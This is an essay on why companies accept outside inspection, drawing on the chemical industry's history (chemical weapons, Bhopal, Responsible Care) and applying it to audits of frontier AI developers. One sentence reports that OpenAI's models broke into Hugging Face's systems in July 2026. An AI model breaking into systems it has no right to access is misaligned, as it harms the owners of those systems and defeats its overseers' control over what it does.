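# Reputation and social license as reasons for AI companies to accept outside verification: the chemical industry's precedent

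## Why a company might want to be inspected

Companies in dangerous industries usually know far more about their own risks than outsiders do. One remedy is verification, in which outsiders with access to non-public information check whether a company does what it says, or what a rule requires. Most companies would rather avoid it because inspectors cost money, take up engineers' time and see things that competitors would like to know. Yet some industries have invited outside checks or even lobbied for them. The chemical industry set up its own safety program, Responsible Care, after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984. It also backed the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a treaty that sends international inspectors into commercial chemical plants.

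Developers of the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now face a similar choice. They have made promises about safety since 2023. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and offers of access for outsiders followed. How much we can learn about those offers from the chemical precedent depends on why the chemical companies acted. They may have wanted to regain the public's trust, but they also had exports to protect and good reason to want to influence rules that were coming anyway.

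### Four grades of checking

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used to train a model. It matters a great deal who does the confirming and on whose terms.

The lowest grade is the company's own report. It is the baseline for everything else, though it isn't strictly verification because no outsider takes part. The company has the best access but also an obvious stake in the answer.

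The next kind of inspection is an audit that the company commissions. Outsiders get access under a contract, and the company has a say in what they see and what they may publish. It can also decline to hire them again. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organizations that assess AI systems, report that AI developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Commissioned audits also vary enormously in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception. In January 2026, they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

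A third grade of inspection takes place under national law. A statute gives inspectors the right to enter, and a company that refuses faces penalties. These powers don't guarantee a tough inspection. *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002) describes an asbestos mine where dust grossly exceeded the legal limits while the regulators, who were close to the company, warned it before they came.

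The highest grade is treaty inspection, in which an international body inspects under an agreement between states. For the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), that body is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. A company cannot stop these inspections at will, and its government cannot stop them without breaking or leaving the treaty.

A company gives up more control with each higher grade of verification, but the checks do not necessarily become more thorough. A treaty inspector might see one building for a day, while a hired auditor spends months with the staff. Outsiders have more reason to believe a check that the company could not steer, but the loss of control also makes it harder to explain why a company would support the higher grades.

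### Social license

Companies often do more than the law requires. One explanation is that they need what managers call a social license, which is acceptance by the public, neighbors, workers and customers, in addition to any legal permit.

Gunningham and colleagues studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that used the same basic technology, and conducted about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, activists and others. Pulp is a commodity, profits are intermittent, and buyers seldom pay extra for a cleaner product. Even so, the mills released on average only 37 percent of the water pollutants that their permits allowed. One mill had spent $13 million on odor control that no law required, and complaints had fallen from more than 300 a year to about 50. A manager there said, "The driver is to pacify the community." Another manager described goodwill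 as a bank balance to draw on when something goes wrong, and admitted that his own mill's balance was zero or worse.

The study treats a company as holding legal, economic and social licenses. The social license has no enforcement mechanism of its own, so angry neighbors have to work through the other two by suing, holding up a permit, pressing politicians or organizing a boycott. The law can give them more power. After New Zealand gave residents the right to challenge a mill's permit, one mill faced 169 submissions and 32 speakers at public hearings, and managers had a strong reason to listen to residents before building anything.

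This argument has limits. Champion, an American paper company, spent $330 million cleaning up a single mill, going well beyond what regulation eventually required. Pulp prices then fell, and in 1999 Champion sold the mill, which had much higher capital costs than its competitors. Smaller companies seem to feel less pressure to begin with. *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, which draws on interviews at 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers, found that the pressure was generally weak and that regulation was still essential. The pulp study also relies largely on managers' own accounts of why they acted, because the researchers found no meaningful way to measure the strength of public pressure.

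The pulp mills are also an imperfect precedent for inspection, because they cut smells and emissions but mostly did not give outsiders the means to check on them. People living downwind can tell whether an odor has gone, but not whether a pressure valve works or the night shift follows procedure. For hazards like these, a company that wants to be trusted needs some way to make its claims believable, and its competitors' conduct starts to matter as much as its own.

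### Shared reputation and free riders

When outsiders cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, they take an accident at one as evidence about the others. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) builds on a 2002 argument by King, Lenox and Barnett that such companies share a "reputation commons". Like a common pasture or fishery, it is a resource that all its users depend on and any one of them can ruin.

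The damage can spread because people lower their opinion of the whole industry, or because they punish everyone when sorting out the guilty is too hard. For example, the US government couldn't establish which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers for the cleanup. Barnett and King also cite a 1985 study of car recalls, which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more on the stock market than the company doing the recalling.

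Lenox (2003) points out in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that when a careful company publishes its own record, outsiders can do little with the figures if its competitors publish nothing to compare them with. Worse, disclosure gives activists something to attack. So the careful company has an interest in raising standards across the industry. But a better reputation for the industry benefits every company in it, including free riders that did nothing to restore trust.

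An industry program does not remove the temptation to free-ride. Some companies will stay out. Others, which Lenox calls laggards, will join for the respectability and change very little. The program can expel laggards only if somebody checks what they do, so even a program created as a substitute for outside scrutiny may need some. It can do even less about companies that never joined, because antitrust law forbids competitors from acting together against them.

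*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applied this reasoning to AI early on, and cited Responsible Care as a sign of how difficult self-regulation is. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes more sharply between ordinary reliability and rare disasters. People who use a chatbot every day can judge its ordinary reliability fairly well, so a company that makes a shoddy product will bear much of the loss itself. But a rare disaster caused by one careless developer could wreck public trust in all of them, and in a fiercely competitive industry each has a reason to skimp on precautions that mostly benefit its rivals. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has a stake in the insurance mandate the article proposes, but this account of developers' incentives doesn't depend on that proposal.

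### Telling the motives apart

A company that accepts outside inspection will nearly always say that it wants to earn the public's trust, even if its real worry is a foreign customer or a bill in the legislature. Public statements are therefore poor evidence of its motives. Minutes and memos from the time are better, and comparisons between companies that faced one pressure but not another may be better still.

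The pulp study compares two mills in the same American state, under the same laws and agencies. One, on a city waterfront in view of downtown offices, had an exemplary environmental record. The other, the main employer in a small, isolated company town, lagged, although its parent corporation apparently had more money. Since both mills faced the same regulation, the difference plausibly came from their neighbors. This is only one pair of mills, and Gunningham and colleagues also found that managers' attitudes mattered a good deal. If companies accept inspection to earn trust, one would expect the most closely watched to move first, to publish bad results along with good ones, and to continue after politicians lose interest.

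If companies act to keep their markets open, only those whose customers insist should act. One exporting mill in British Columbia cut its chlorine-related emissions below those of the province's other mills, which were under the same provincial rules, because European buyers wanted chlorine-free paper. The American textile industry's environmental code fits this pattern too. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice*, a chapter on trade associations' environmental programs, that only about a third of the textile association's members took part, and that they tended to supply brands such as The Gap and Levi's, which had codes of their own.

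A company that accepts inspection to head off stricter rules leaves different evidence of its motive. It makes the offer when a law looks likely, proposes weaker checks in place of stronger ones, and scales the offer back if the law fails to pass. Lenox calls the threat of regulation the most obvious pressure behind self-regulation, and Nash suggests that industry codes serve mainly to deflect regulation. A company that wants to shape the rules instead accepts that binding inspection is coming, or even asks for it, and bargains over the text. Large companies can benefit from this, because a law based on their own practices ends free riding and may also shut out cheaper rivals. Drafts of the law and lobbying records are the place to look for evidence of this motive.

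A company's motives for accepting inspection will often overlap. European paper buyers wanted chlorine-free pulp partly because Greenpeace had organized a boycott in Germany, so some of the market pressure was indirect public pressure. It is probably better to ask whether any one motive would have been enough without the others than to look for the one true motive, because the first question is easier to answer.

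### The sum a company has to do

All this fits into a simple rule. A company accepts inspection when

**expected loss avoided + market access gained > cost of inspection + value of secrets exposed**

The expected loss avoided is the reduction in the chance of a disaster, multiplied by what the disaster would cost this company. That cost can include lost customers, lawsuits, and the stricter regulation that would follow, so the first term covers both trust and heading off rules as motives. Lenox reports a narrower version of this argument from the economists Segerson and Dawson. Some companies will join a voluntary program even if others free-ride, as long as membership costs them less than the regulation or sanctions they would face without it.

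In this example, which uses invented numbers, five firms make the same hazardous product. A disaster at any of them would cost the industry $10 billion in lost trust, and each firm would bear $2 billion of that because outsiders cannot tell the firms apart. An audit costs a firm $60 million and cuts the chance of a disaster by two percentage points. For now, the example assigns zero value to secrets and market access.

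One audit is worth $200 million to the industry (2 percent of $10 billion). But the firm that pays for it gets only a fifth of that, $40 million, and is $20 million out of pocket. If all five firms did it, the chance would fall by ten points, each would save $200 million, and after paying for its own audit each would be $140 million better off. For any single firm, the position compared with no audits at all looks like this:

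| | This firm pays for an audit | This firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| No other firm pays | −$20 million | $0 |
| All four others pay | +$140 million | +$160 million |

Whatever the others do, a firm comes out $20 million ahead by not paying. So none volunteers, and all five forgo the $140 million.

Small changes can determine whether a firm gains from an audit. An audit would be worthwhile if it qualified the firm for a contract that was closed to unaudited firms and worth more than $20 million in profit. If firms differed in size, one that stood to bear more than 30 percent of the loss would benefit from an audit even if no other firm had one, which may be part of why large companies tend to lead these programs. But if an audit exposed secrets worth more than $140 million, even an agreement binding all five firms would leave each worse off. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to reduce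 this exposure, such as showing the most sensitive material on site to only a few of the auditors, under strict nondisclosure agreements.

The biggest change comes from an audit that lets outsiders tell the firms apart. Suppose the chance of a disaster starts at 15 percent, with each firm contributing three points. The other four firms' failures cost our firm an expected $240 million (12 percent of $2 billion). If customers and regulators spared an audited firm a tenth of that loss, the audit would bring in another $24 million. Its total benefit would be $64 million against a cost of $60 million, so the firm would buy it out of self-interest alone. If outsiders spared it the whole loss, the net gain would be $220 million. The reward shrinks as other firms join, because there is less expected loss to be spared. Once the other four have been audited, outsiders would have to spare the fifth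 firm a quarter of the remaining loss to make its audit worth buying.

This only works if the audit is believable. Barnett and King argue that taking part must be too burdensome for weak performers but worthwhile for strong ones, that somebody credible (usually a third party) must certify the results, and that outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual companies. King adds, in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, that programs need credible sanctions. A company's own report fails the certification condition, while a commissioned audit may meet it, depending on how much of the audit the company controls.

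The example also assumes that the effects of the five audits add up, which may not be true. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, which draws on the European chlorine industry, argues that an industry's reputation increasingly behaves like a chain. In the extreme case, the danger depends entirely on the least careful firm. Four audits then achieve nothing, and the fifth delivers the whole ten-point reduction, worth $200 million to the firm that pays $60 million for it. Free riding is no longer attractive, because a firm that trusts the other four to pay will want to pay too. But one stubborn or reckless firm can waste the others' money, which gives the four careful firms a good reason to want compulsory inspection.

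## 1960s to 1984: the chemical industry turns away from chemical weapons

American chemical companies defended chemical weapons for decades before they supported a treaty against them, and they began to change their minds well before Bhopal. Some of them had made poison gas during the First World War. In 1925 the United States led the drafting of the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas in war but let countries make and store it and provided for no inspections. Part of the industry then lobbied the Senate not to ratify the protocol, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a background paper by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

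The companies had many allies in opposing the Geneva Protocol. Meselson, in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, describes the National Association for Chemical Defense, a large lobby whose express purpose was to prevent ratification. Supporters of the Protocol had no comparable lobby. Opponents in the Senate argued that gas was fairly humane because it killed or permanently injured a smaller share of its casualties than high explosives did. *U.S. Ratification Failure*, a short online history, lists the chief of the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, veterans' groups and the American Chemical Society among those lobbying against the Protocol, so it is hard to say how much the companies themselves contributed. The Senate had unanimously approved an identical ban a few years earlier, but in 1926 it sent the Protocol back to committee. The United States did not ratify it until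 1975.

Chemical companies were still lobbying for chemical warfare around 1960. They funded the Armed Forces Chemical Association, a group of military officers and industry executives that joined the Army Chemical Corps in asking for more money. The Pentagon's yearly spending on chemical and biological warfare research rose from $35 million to $158 million between 1959 and 1964. These figures come from HuffPost UK's *What Happened to the US Army's Chemical Weapons?*, which summarizes research by the political scientist Karen Winzoski.

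### Napalm, Agent Orange and Love Canal

Military work began to cause trouble for chemical companies during the Vietnam War. Dow Chemical made napalm, an incendiary that American forces dropped there. In 1966 and 1967, students held hundreds of demonstrations when Dow's recruiters visited their campuses. At the University of Wisconsin, they blocked access to job interviews, and police removed them by force. Consumers boycotted Saran Wrap, Dow's plastic food wrap. Protesters could make it harder for Dow to hire chemists and sell kitchen goods, even though they could not stop the military from buying napalm.

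Agent Orange, a herbicide that the military used to strip leaves from trees, did its damage more slowly. The process for making one of its ingredients also produced a dioxin, a highly toxic compound that researchers linked to cancers and to birth defects in animals. The Pentagon stopped buying herbicides from private firms in 1970, after reports of widespread environmental damage. Studies it commissioned could not establish whether dioxin had caused veterans' illnesses. Even so, in 1984 seven companies, including Dow and Monsanto, settled a lawsuit by agreeing to pay $180 million to veterans and their survivors. Monsanto's share was about $83 million. The companies then sued the federal government to make it share the cost, and lost. Keller (1985) reported in *The bidding to make Poison Gas* that no group of injury plaintiffs had ever received a larger award, and that Dow's managers still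 blamed the government for getting them involved.

Between 1942 and 1952, Hooker Chemical buried waste containing dioxins in what became the Love Canal neighborhood of Niagara Falls, New York. It then sold the land to the local school board with a warning about building on it. Developers built houses and a school anyway. In the 1970s residents saw chemicals oozing up through their lawns and noticed unusual numbers of birth defects and illnesses. The government moved them out, and Hooker's parent company, Occidental Petroleum, paid $200 million toward the cleanup. Because the industry shared a reputation, Love Canal probably also hurt companies that had never buried anything there. It also made new publicity about poison gas even less welcome.

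### The 1978 decision and its three reasons

The main American trade association for chemical companies, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), began to support negotiations for a global ban on chemical weapons in 1978, six years before Bhopal. It was then still called the Manufacturing Chemists' Association. By 1993 its 180 members owned more than 90 percent of the country's chemical production capacity. The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons for the decision:

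- The American industry no longer made chemical weapons, so it had no economic stake in them.
- The association thought it better to take part in the negotiations and shape the treaty than to have an unsatisfactory one presented to it.
- Industry representatives saw a public-relations gain in strongly supporting a ban, and serious damage to the industry's image in opposing one.

In 1978 a ban would have cost the companies almost no current business, because President Nixon had halted production of chemical weapons in 1969 and the Army had made most of its earlier nerve gas in government-owned arsenals. This first reason explains why the companies didn't object, and it left them free to act on the other two, but it doesn't explain why they helped. The wish to shape the treaty mattered only if a treaty seemed at least possible. The public-relations reason applied even if the negotiations failed,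 because a company that defended nerve gas would still have reminded the public of napalm.

The paper does not rank these reasons. It appeared 15 years after the decision and cites no document from 1978 to support them, and its outside reviewers included employees of the CMA and Dow. It is good evidence of how the industry later explained itself, but weaker evidence of the association's motives at the time. The campus protests and boycotts came early enough that they could have influenced the decision, but the Agent Orange settlement came six years after it.

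Companies also risked little by supporting a ban in 1978. Diplomats in Geneva had been working on one since the early 1970s without much progress, and inspections of American plants were not imminent. The CMA's board adopted a formal policy of working for the treaty only in October 1987, nearly three years after Bhopal.

### The Army looks for suppliers

In the 1980s the Army asked the companies to make ingredients for nerve gas again. It feared that its old stockpile would leak and wanted to replace it with binary weapons. A binary shell holds two less dangerous chemicals in separate containers, which break open when the shell is fired, and the chemicals mix in flight to form a nerve agent. In December 1981 the Army invited manufacturers to bid to produce chemicals for sarin, one such agent. The Pentagon also asked large companies whether they would make a component of VX, another nerve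 agent. Every company it contacted refused, according to HuffPost UK. In 1983 the Senate approved $35 million for a plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, where the Army could make the ingredients itself.

The Army still wanted private suppliers, and by 1985 it expected to award $1.5 billion in contracts. Keller found that Olin was the only Fortune 500 chemical company that had entered the bidding. Dow, Monsanto, Union Carbide and DuPont were not interested. DuPont made plutonium for American nuclear weapons, so it can hardly have objected to weapons in general. The other finalist was a joint bid by an engineering firm, Crawford & Russell, and Vertac, a Memphis herbicide maker with sales of only $60 million.

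Vertac's spokesman explained why his company could bid: "We don't have to worry about housewives not buying our Saran Wrap." Olin already made ammunition, and its consumer goods were mostly skis and swimming pool chemicals. Others in the industry told Keller that this range was narrow enough for Olin to avoid a backlash. A former Dow executive who edited *Chemical Week* summed up the larger companies' attitude as "who needs it". By then Bhopal had given these companies another reason to fear lawsuits, so the refusals of 1981 and 1982 are the better evidence that the industry had already changed.

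Even defensive work could provoke opposition. In 1983 the consulting firm Arthur D. Little opened a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and took military contracts to develop protective clothing and decontamination methods. It kept small quantities of nerve agents for the experiments. Environmentalists worried about leaks, and peace activists objected to any work connected with chemical warfare. The city's health commissioner ordered the work to stop, and in 1985 the state's highest court sided with the city. As with the pulp mills, local opposition was effective because the law backed it.

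The last refusals concerned thionyl chloride, a common ingredient of pesticides and plastics that the Army needed to make sarin. The Army's leftover supply from the 1950s ran out in January 1990. Only two American companies made enough of the chemical: Occidental Chemical, which had the same parent company as Hooker, and Mobay, a subsidiary of the German company Bayer. Newsweek's *A Chemical Reaction* (1990) reported that the Pentagon needed 160,000 pounds by June 2 or it risked losing $47 million for the program. Both companies refused to sell. A Mobay spokesman told TIME, "It's not ethical to get involved," and both companies said their policies barred sales for chemical weapons.

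The government could have forced the companies to sell. In March the Pentagon confirmed that it was considering using the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the government to compel sales for national security, according to the Roanoke Times' *Pentagon May Force Gas Sales* (1990). It never used the act. According to HuffPost UK, Winzoski's explanation is that the Pentagon expected the companies to use a court fight to tell Americans that the Army, not the industry, was responsible for chemical weapons. If that is right, the companies' wish to protect their image gave them bargaining power.

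In May the Bush administration offered to stop binary production, and on June 1 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons altogether. The companies seem to have been only part of the reason for the offer, although the summary in HuffPost UK presents it as a necessity they had forced on the government. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors, describes other reasons the program was failing. The supplier of the shells' steel and plastic canisters could not clear its backlog by October 1, as the law required before the Army could spend that year's money. A new chemical plant at Pine Bluff, due in October 1989, would not be finished before the end of August 1990. The lack of thionyl chloride might have kept the plant idle even then, but the Army would have missed its deadline even with the chemical. Better relations with Moscow presumably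 mattered too.

### Public image or small contracts?

Winzoski's *Opting Out of the Iron Triangle* (Nonproliferation Review, 2011) makes the fullest case that reputation was the main cause. The triangle is the supposed alliance of military officers, legislators and weapons makers, who all gain from higher military spending. Winzoski argues that the chemical industry left this alliance largely to repair the damage that Agent Orange and other scandals had done to its image. To explain why companies would go further and help negotiate a treaty that might cost them money, the article draws on research on American regulation, which found that an industry will support expensive rules if they help restore its image and secure larger profits in the long run.

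The evidence comes mainly from trade journals such as *Chemical & Engineering News* and *Chemical Week*, published between 1959 and 2005. An earlier thesis by Winzoski, *The effects of American scientific communities and industry* (2007), added interviews with people from industry, government and universities who had worked on weapons policy. Trade journals record what executives said at the time, often to other people in the business, but these were still public statements. The interviews rely on people's memories of the 1970s and 1980s, decades after the events.

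The two works also describe the motive differently. The thesis concludes that companies involved in defense can pursue "more enlightened ends" than their own financial interests. The article treats repairing the industry's image as partly a way to protect future profits. The article's account fits better with what the companies told Keller in 1985, when nearly everyone talked about business and hardly anyone mentioned ethics.

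A simpler explanation is that the weapons contracts were too small to bother with. The latest offer for the binary program was worth $124.5 million, about 0.04 percent of the American chemical industry's 1989 sales of $295 billion, and much of the money would have gone to government plants anyway. The work was also unattractive because there was no larger commercial market for the exact compounds the Army wanted, Congress could cancel the program in any year, and the plants would go on standby once the stockpile was full. Monsanto told Keller that nerve gas was "just not our niche". Winzoski also accepts that the low value of the contracts may have played a part.

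The small size of the contracts cannot fully explain why the industry turned away from chemical weapons, because the contracts were already small when the industry was lobbying for them. In 1964 the Pentagon spent $158 million on chemical and biological warfare research. Even if all of it had gone to chemical companies, it would have equaled less than 0.6 percent of the industry's 1960 sales of $27.7 billion. That share later shrank a great deal, but companies don't normally turn down small orders just because their sales have grown.

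The thionyl chloride dispute is even harder to explain by size alone. Occidental and Mobay already made the chemical and sold it to other customers, so they could have supplied the roughly 73 metric tons the Army wanted without building a plant or entering a new line of business. Refusing meant a public quarrel with the Pentagon and possibly a court order. The companies must have expected the sale to harm them in some way. Mobay's concern may have been more specific than the industry's bad name, since, as Newsweek pointed out, German authorities were investigating Bayer over sales of equipment that Iran could use to make chemical weapons.

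The 1985 bidding is less conclusive. Vertac had no consumer brands to protect, but it was also so small that an Army contract could have transformed it, so its bid fits both explanations. Olin is better evidence, though it is only one company. It was large and wanted the work anyway, and it differed from Dow in its ties to the military and its lower exposure to consumers.

The companies' concern for their reputation and the small size of the contracts explain their refusal better together than separately. Suppose a company had received the whole $124.5 million and kept 10 percent (an invented figure) as profit, or about $12 million. Monsanto's share of the Agent Orange settlement was $83 million, so a 15 percent chance of another bill like that would have meant an expected loss as large as the profit, before counting any boycott or lost recruit. With a much larger contract, the same fear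 might not have been enough to make a company refuse.

The fear of a bad reputation is harder to separate from the fear of being sued. Dow's public affairs manager in Washington told Keller that if the company ever reconsidered, the key question would be indemnification, a government promise to cover its legal losses. That suggests Dow might have tolerated some bad press if it had been protected from those losses. Public anger and lawsuits also made each other worse, and a company could avoid both by staying out of nerve gas.

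Refusing weapons work was also far easier than accepting inspection. Dow could turn the Army down without opening a plant to outsiders, exposing a trade secret or changing how it handled dangerous chemicals.

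## 1984 to 2005: Bhopal, Responsible Care and the move to outside audits

After Bhopal, chemical companies could no longer protect their image by staying out of nerve gas, because the danger now lay in their ordinary business. Just after midnight on December 3, 1984, methyl isocyanate, a very toxic chemical used to make pesticides, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal and spread through the surrounding neighborhoods. Nobody knows exactly how many people it killed. *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* (Kalra, Henderson and Raines, 1995) gives a range of 2,000 to 5,000, while Barnett and King give 3,000 to 10,000. Some of the difference probably comes from people who died of their injuries later. *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994) puts the toll at about 4,000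 deaths and 200,000 injuries. Union Carbide blamed the leak on a saboteur, while others blamed poor maintenance and badly trained staff.

In 1989 Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million, about two and a half times the Agent Orange settlement, but there were far more victims. An equal split among 204,000 people would be about $2,300 each. A settlement of that size would not have ruined a large chemical company, so the industry's alarm must have had other causes as well.

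### Why the whole industry took the blame

Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, said of Bhopal, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." That view suited Carbide, but its competitors agreed. A Dow vice president later recalled realizing that Dow could have the best record in the world and still suffer from another company's accident. According to Barnett and King, who collected these remarks, insurers also became wary of anything to do with chemicals, including plants that posed no danger to the public.

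The industry's own polls partly explain this. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. Nash points out that chemical companies sell mostly to other manufacturers, so people hear about the leaks but rarely connect the companies with the household goods that depend on their products.

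Americans also had some reason to be suspicious, and the industry could hardly dismiss Bhopal as something that happened only in poor countries. Neil Gunningham, the first author of the pulp mill study, cites an estimate in *Policing Pollution* (1994) that 17 accidents in the United States between 1964 and 1989 released chemicals in greater volumes, and of greater toxicity, than the gas at Bhopal. In 1985 Union Carbide had another leak, at its pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia.

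Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and the share with an unfavorable one rose from 40 to 58 percent. Bhopal can't account for all of this, since Love Canal was in the news at the start of the decade and the Exxon Valdez oil spill came near the end. By 1990, according to another poll that Gunningham cites, only the tobacco industry was less acceptable to the public.

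### What investors expected

Share prices roughly indicate how much investors expected the disaster to cost other companies. Kalra and colleagues studied chemical companies listed on the two main New York exchanges. They divided them into three groups: Union Carbide, other companies that used isocyanates or related compounds, and the rest. The table shows how much each group's share prices moved after accounting for the movement of the overall market.

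| | First five trading days | Lowest point | 20 trading days after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Carbide | −26% | −34% | −26% |
| Companies using similar chemicals | −1.9% | −2.7% | +1.1% |
| Other chemical companies | −1.2% | −1.7% | +0.2% |

The competitors' losses were small and disappeared within a month, leaving gains too small to distinguish from zero. On this evidence alone, Bhopal's damage to the chemical industry was mostly limited to Union Carbide.

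Blacconiere and Patten also found a significant fall in the share prices of other chemical companies, but the fall was smaller for companies whose financial reports before the leak had said more about their environmental affairs. Blacconiere and Patten's explanation is that investors took this disclosure as a sign that a company was managing the cost of future regulation. If so, investors worried about public anger partly because it could lead to new laws, and they gave companies credit for information the companies had supplied themselves. But the companies that disclosed more may simply have been better run.

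The law came in 1986, when Congress amended the Superfund statute on toxic waste and, in the same act, required plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals every year. *Environmental Information and Market Reactions to Environmental Legislation* found some evidence of the same pattern in the market's response, with chemical companies that had disclosed more suffering smaller losses.

The longer-term damage to competitors came through later accidents. "Every chemical incident becomes a national story now," a Monsanto manager complained in 1985. Barnett and King studied how the shares of 735 companies with chemical operations moved after 92 accidents at other companies between 1980 and 2000. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. An average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their share value before Bhopal, and about 1.1 percent between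 Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care in the United States.

For comparison, *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* examined 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005 and found that petrochemical companies lost an average of 1.3 percent of their market value in the two days after a disaster. The two studies use different samples and time windows, but as a rough comparison, a competitor's accident in the late 1980s apparently could reduce a company's market value about as much as one of its own would a few years later. Barnett and King think executives worried more about another very large accident, and they do not claim that losses of this size drove companies to act. That seems right, since a 1 percent loss is well within the normal movement of a share price.

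### A program without inspectors

The industry's main response was Responsible Care, which began in Canada. Accounts disagree about whether it predates Bhopal. The Chemical Institute of Canada's *Responsible Care* (2014) dates the program's guiding principles to 1979 but also describes them as following the disaster, which happened in 1984. *Caring about responsible care* (Basta, 2004), a trade magazine column, describes the program as a response to Bhopal and puts its 20th anniversary in 2005. Most likely, the Canadian trade association wrote a statement of principles before Bhopal and turned it into a working program in 1985. If so, the disaster gave companies a reason to take an existing idea seriously.

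The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the program for the United States in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. Companies had to take part to stay in the association. They signed up to ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers.

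King and Lenox point out that the codes required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for results. Under the pollution code, for example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it could choose how much and by what means. It could redesign a production process or use less paper in its offices.

Each member graded its own progress once a year on a form signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the forms, and at first only the consultant who added up the results for the whole membership saw each company's results. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association's stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the program, but it never expelled one, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

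The association tightened the rules slowly. Nash reports that in 1996 the association gave members until the end of 1999 to put all the practices in place. It also began giving the names of slow companies to a committee of its board, whose members urged those companies to do more. Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance, but to show the ranking only to them.

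Gunningham mentions three reasons companies wanted such a program: stricter regulation, trouble persuading towns to accept new plants, and difficulty recruiting scientists and managers. All three depend on what the public thinks of the industry. One executive said the large companies had realized they could not "advertise their way out of it". According to Lenox, the association said openly that it hoped to avoid costly government regulation.

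Internal documents would be better evidence than these public statements. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, cites research by Michael Givel that used the association's formerly confidential papers. Givel concluded that the program was a publicity effort to hold off regulation. Companies may still have wanted public trust, because a calmer public would make new laws less likely, but his conclusion suggests that trust was often a means of avoiding regulation.

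The membership supports a similar conclusion, though less clearly. King and Lenox found that members tended to be larger, more focused on chemicals and better known than other chemical companies. (They measured fame by asking business students in New York which names they recognized.) One would expect such companies to suffer most from the industry's bad name. But members were also dirtier than other companies of similar size in the same lines of business, and a dirty company may join to deflect criticism. Most members had also belonged to the association before the program existed, so they had to accept the codes or leave. Staying is a weaker sign of enthusiasm than joining to take part.

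### What the members did

An early study, which Nash summarizes, looked at 16 mid-sized members in 1995. Some said the program had changed little except their paperwork, while others described it as a whole new way of thinking. Nearly all had increased their contact with local communities, and many interviewees said this was the whole purpose of Responsible Care. All 16 had also started checking the safety practices of the carriers that moved their chemicals.

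King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other companies. They used the reports of toxic releases that plants had to file with the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, they weighted each by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what one would expect from its workforce and line of business.

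Responsible Care members improved more slowly than nonmembers. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over this period, but the faster improvement after 1990 came from companies outside the program. Members improved at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to the companies that had not joined.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test isn't very powerful, because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The study measured only toxic releases, while the program also covered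 accidents, transport and relations with neighbors.

Companies that join a program differ from those that don't, and these differences may affect their pollution whether or not the program works. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for this using conditions at a company's other plants. In their working paper's example, political pressure over a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it would not directly change pollution from a Dow plant in Louisiana. If Dow joined partly because of the pressure in New Jersey, pollution in Louisiana provides some evidence of the effect of membership. This assumes that Dow doesn't use what it learns in New Jersey to clean up its Louisiana plant, which may not always be true.

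With data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants of nonmembers. Members' pollution was not necessarily rising in absolute terms, because pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year. The relative increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline. The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The working paper, which used a smaller sample, found increases of 7 to 9 percent in pollution per employee in some analyses and no significant change in others. Neither paper found that the program reduced pollution on average.

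King and Lenox argue that the program could make pollution worse because membership worked like insurance. After an accident, a company with a bad record could point to the program as proof that it had followed accepted practice, and outsiders could not easily tell it from a careful member. With less pressure on it, the company could put less effort into reducing its emissions.

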